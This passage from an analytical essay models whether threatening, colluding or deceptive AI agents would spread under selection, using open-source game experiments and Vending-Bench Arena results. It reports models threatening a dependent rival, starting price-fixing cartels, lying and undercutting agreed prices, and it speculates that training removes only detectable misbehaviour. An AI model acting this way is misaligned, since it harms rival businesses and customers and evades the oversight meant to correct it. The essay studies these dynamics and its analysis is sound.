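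In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's source code. One type of agent had instructions only to maximize its payoff, another had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was free to deceive. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate the replicator dynamics.

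In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types were each stable once common. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the other player takes one of their coins, the pure payoff maximizers replaced both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Coin Game because tit-for-tat is simple to program, while a similar strategy for moving around a grid is harder.

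Even a few agents that always defect can reduce cooperation without spreading. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put five such agents in a population of 104. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, 83% of moves over five rounds were cooperative, compared with 95% without the defectors. Since the defectors never cooperated, the other 99 agents must have cooperated on about 87% of their moves. If everyone met the defectors equally often, that drop is too large to come only from the others refusing to cooperate with the defectors, so they probably cooperated less with each other too. Chen and colleagues kept the number of defectors fixed, so the experiment can't show whether selection would favor them.

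These four experiments cover defection, and in one case deception, but not threats. In the open-source games, a program could in principle have committed itself to punishing any program that did not give way, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not look for this. The success of retaliators in these tournaments is not evidence that refusers would succeed, because a player gains by no longer cooperating with a constant defector, whereas an agent in the threat game loses more by refusing than by yielding. To test whether refusers would succeed, a tournament would have to let agents make demands and take a loss to harm those that refuse.

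### Competing vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a market, since its agents can email, trade with and pay one another. In this simulation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview threatened a dependent rival. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card, the testers had access only to earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic expected the final one to behave at least modestly better.

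Models have exploited their rivals in this simulation without threatening them. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. If the baseline is no sale, this was a hard bargain rather than a threat. GPT-5.1 did badly by comparison, mostly because it trusted its suppliers and surroundings too much.

Conduct fluctuated across later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors but also performed worse. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behavior. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices, much as Mythos Preview had done. It also started every price-fixing agreement in five competitions, but finished behind both Opus 4.8, which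 joined cartels when invited, and GPT-5.5, which never joined one.

In July, bad conduct and high profits went together. Reece (2026) quotes an account in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. The drinks cost $1.50 each, so undercutting by one cent reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and increased its profit if sales rose by at least 1.6%. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

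These results don't establish whether misconduct is profitable, because there were few runs and the models also differ in how well they buy stock and set prices. The simulation ends after a year, so nobody has observed which agents would spread. The results affect selection only if people use them to choose or redesign models.

People may also choose agents based on faulty reports. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechFeed, that figure was Opus 5's average when it ran a machine with no competitors, and Sol won the competition.

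### When copies meet copies

Agents built on the same model may often deal with each other, for instance when a company uses one model in every department. An agent that threatens will then often threaten its own copies, and their losses cancel out its gains.

To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone yields and that making a threat costs the threatener w, for example in time or lost goodwill. A share a of each agent's meetings is with its own type, and the rest are random. When a threatening yielder gets the chance to threaten, it gains d and pays w. But its copies are just as likely to threaten it, so it also loses ad on average for every chance of its own. Its net gain per chance is therefore (1 − a)d − w. Non-threatening yielders earn 0 among themselves, so threateners can invade when

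(1 − a)d > w.

With d = 2 and w = 0.5, threateners can invade as long as less than three quarters of their meetings are with their own type. When they can invade, they completely replace the non-threatening yielders. If w is greater than (1 − a)d, threateners die out even if they start as a majority. When making a threat doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, meeting their own type slows the spread of threateners but doesn't stop it.

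If agents meet copies of themselves often enough, even refusers that never threaten can invade a population of agents that threaten and yield to threats, which was impossible in the original threat game. A rare refuser loses h whenever a resident threatens it, but each resident loses w by making threats that gain it nothing on balance. Refusers can invade when (1 − a)h is less than w, where a is the share of a rare refuser's meetings that are with its own type. With h = 3 and w = 0.5, that share must be more than five sixths.

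Threateners are held back only if they meet other threateners more often than non-threateners do. A large market share alone does not create this difference. If one model runs 80% of all agents and they meet at random, its rivals also meet it 80% of the time.

The condition also assumes that threateners treat copies of themselves like any other agent. If they recognized and spared their copies, they would lose w only when they had something to gain, and could invade whenever d exceeded w, no matter how often copies met. Agents that can identify their opponents from how they play, as the learning-aware agents could, might learn to spare their copies.

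### How developers and rules could change the payoffs

A fine raises w. If half of all meetings are with an agent's own type, d = 2, and w is 0.5 before the fine, an expected fine of more than 0.5 per threat deters threateners when everyone yields. If meetings were entirely random, the fine would have to exceed 1.5. Rules could also reduce d, for instance by requiring a person to approve any large concession an agent makes.

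Developers can penalize threats during training, but only those they detect. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, and speculated that the model's limits depended on how easily others could detect the behavior rather than how much harm it did. It cautioned against reading too much into one evaluation. If training works this way, it might remove open threats and leave agents that punish without warning.

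Developers can also make refusal the default. In the threat game, threatening stops benefiting the threatener once two thirds of agents refuse, but selection does not keep the share that high. A developer whose model ran 70% of agents could pass that threshold with a single release. Until the remaining threateners disappeared, its customers would be worse off than people whose agents yield, so some might switch models or change their agent's instructions. A later release could undo the protection just as quickly.

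If agents act through readable programs, threateners could recognize refusers in advance. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests, the best model was 88% accurate at predicting from a strategy's code whether the strategy would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. Recognizing refusers is a different task, but in the threat game, refusing is better than yielding once threateners recognize refusers a little more than a third of the time. Threateners would learn much less from the code of a program that calls a language model for its decisions.

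### Customers who want hard bargainers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training agents to be generous is often not enough, since an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference when its user could get a better deal. Users may want agents that threaten for the same reason. With random meetings, d = 2 and w = 0.5, an agent that threatens yielders gets its user 0.75 more per meeting than one that doesn't, whatever the other agents do. If all users choose agents that threaten yielders, each user loses 0.25 per meeting. All users would therefore benefit from a rule against threats, but each would benefit more if only their own agent were exempt.

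A developer with a large market share has more reason to object to threats, because its customers threaten each other. Suppose its model runs 80% of agents and starts making threats, while the other 20% never threaten, and everyone yields to threats. Its customers then lose an average of 0.05 per meeting, while its rivals' customers lose 0.8. Anyone who compares the two groups' profits will still prefer the threatening model. The developer may therefore gain market share with a product that leaves its own customers worse off than before.

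Good conduct can also be a selling point. Blockchain News' *GPT 5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs Vending Bench Arena* reports that OpenAI's chief executive highlighted results in which cleaner tactics beat deception. Good conduct may attract buyers as long as the better-behaved model also makes more money, but Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less profit.

Customers who want a hard bargainer don't necessarily need one that threatens, as the Claude models showed in the scheduling experiment. They have a reason to prefer a threatening agent only when a threat would win more than firmness alone.
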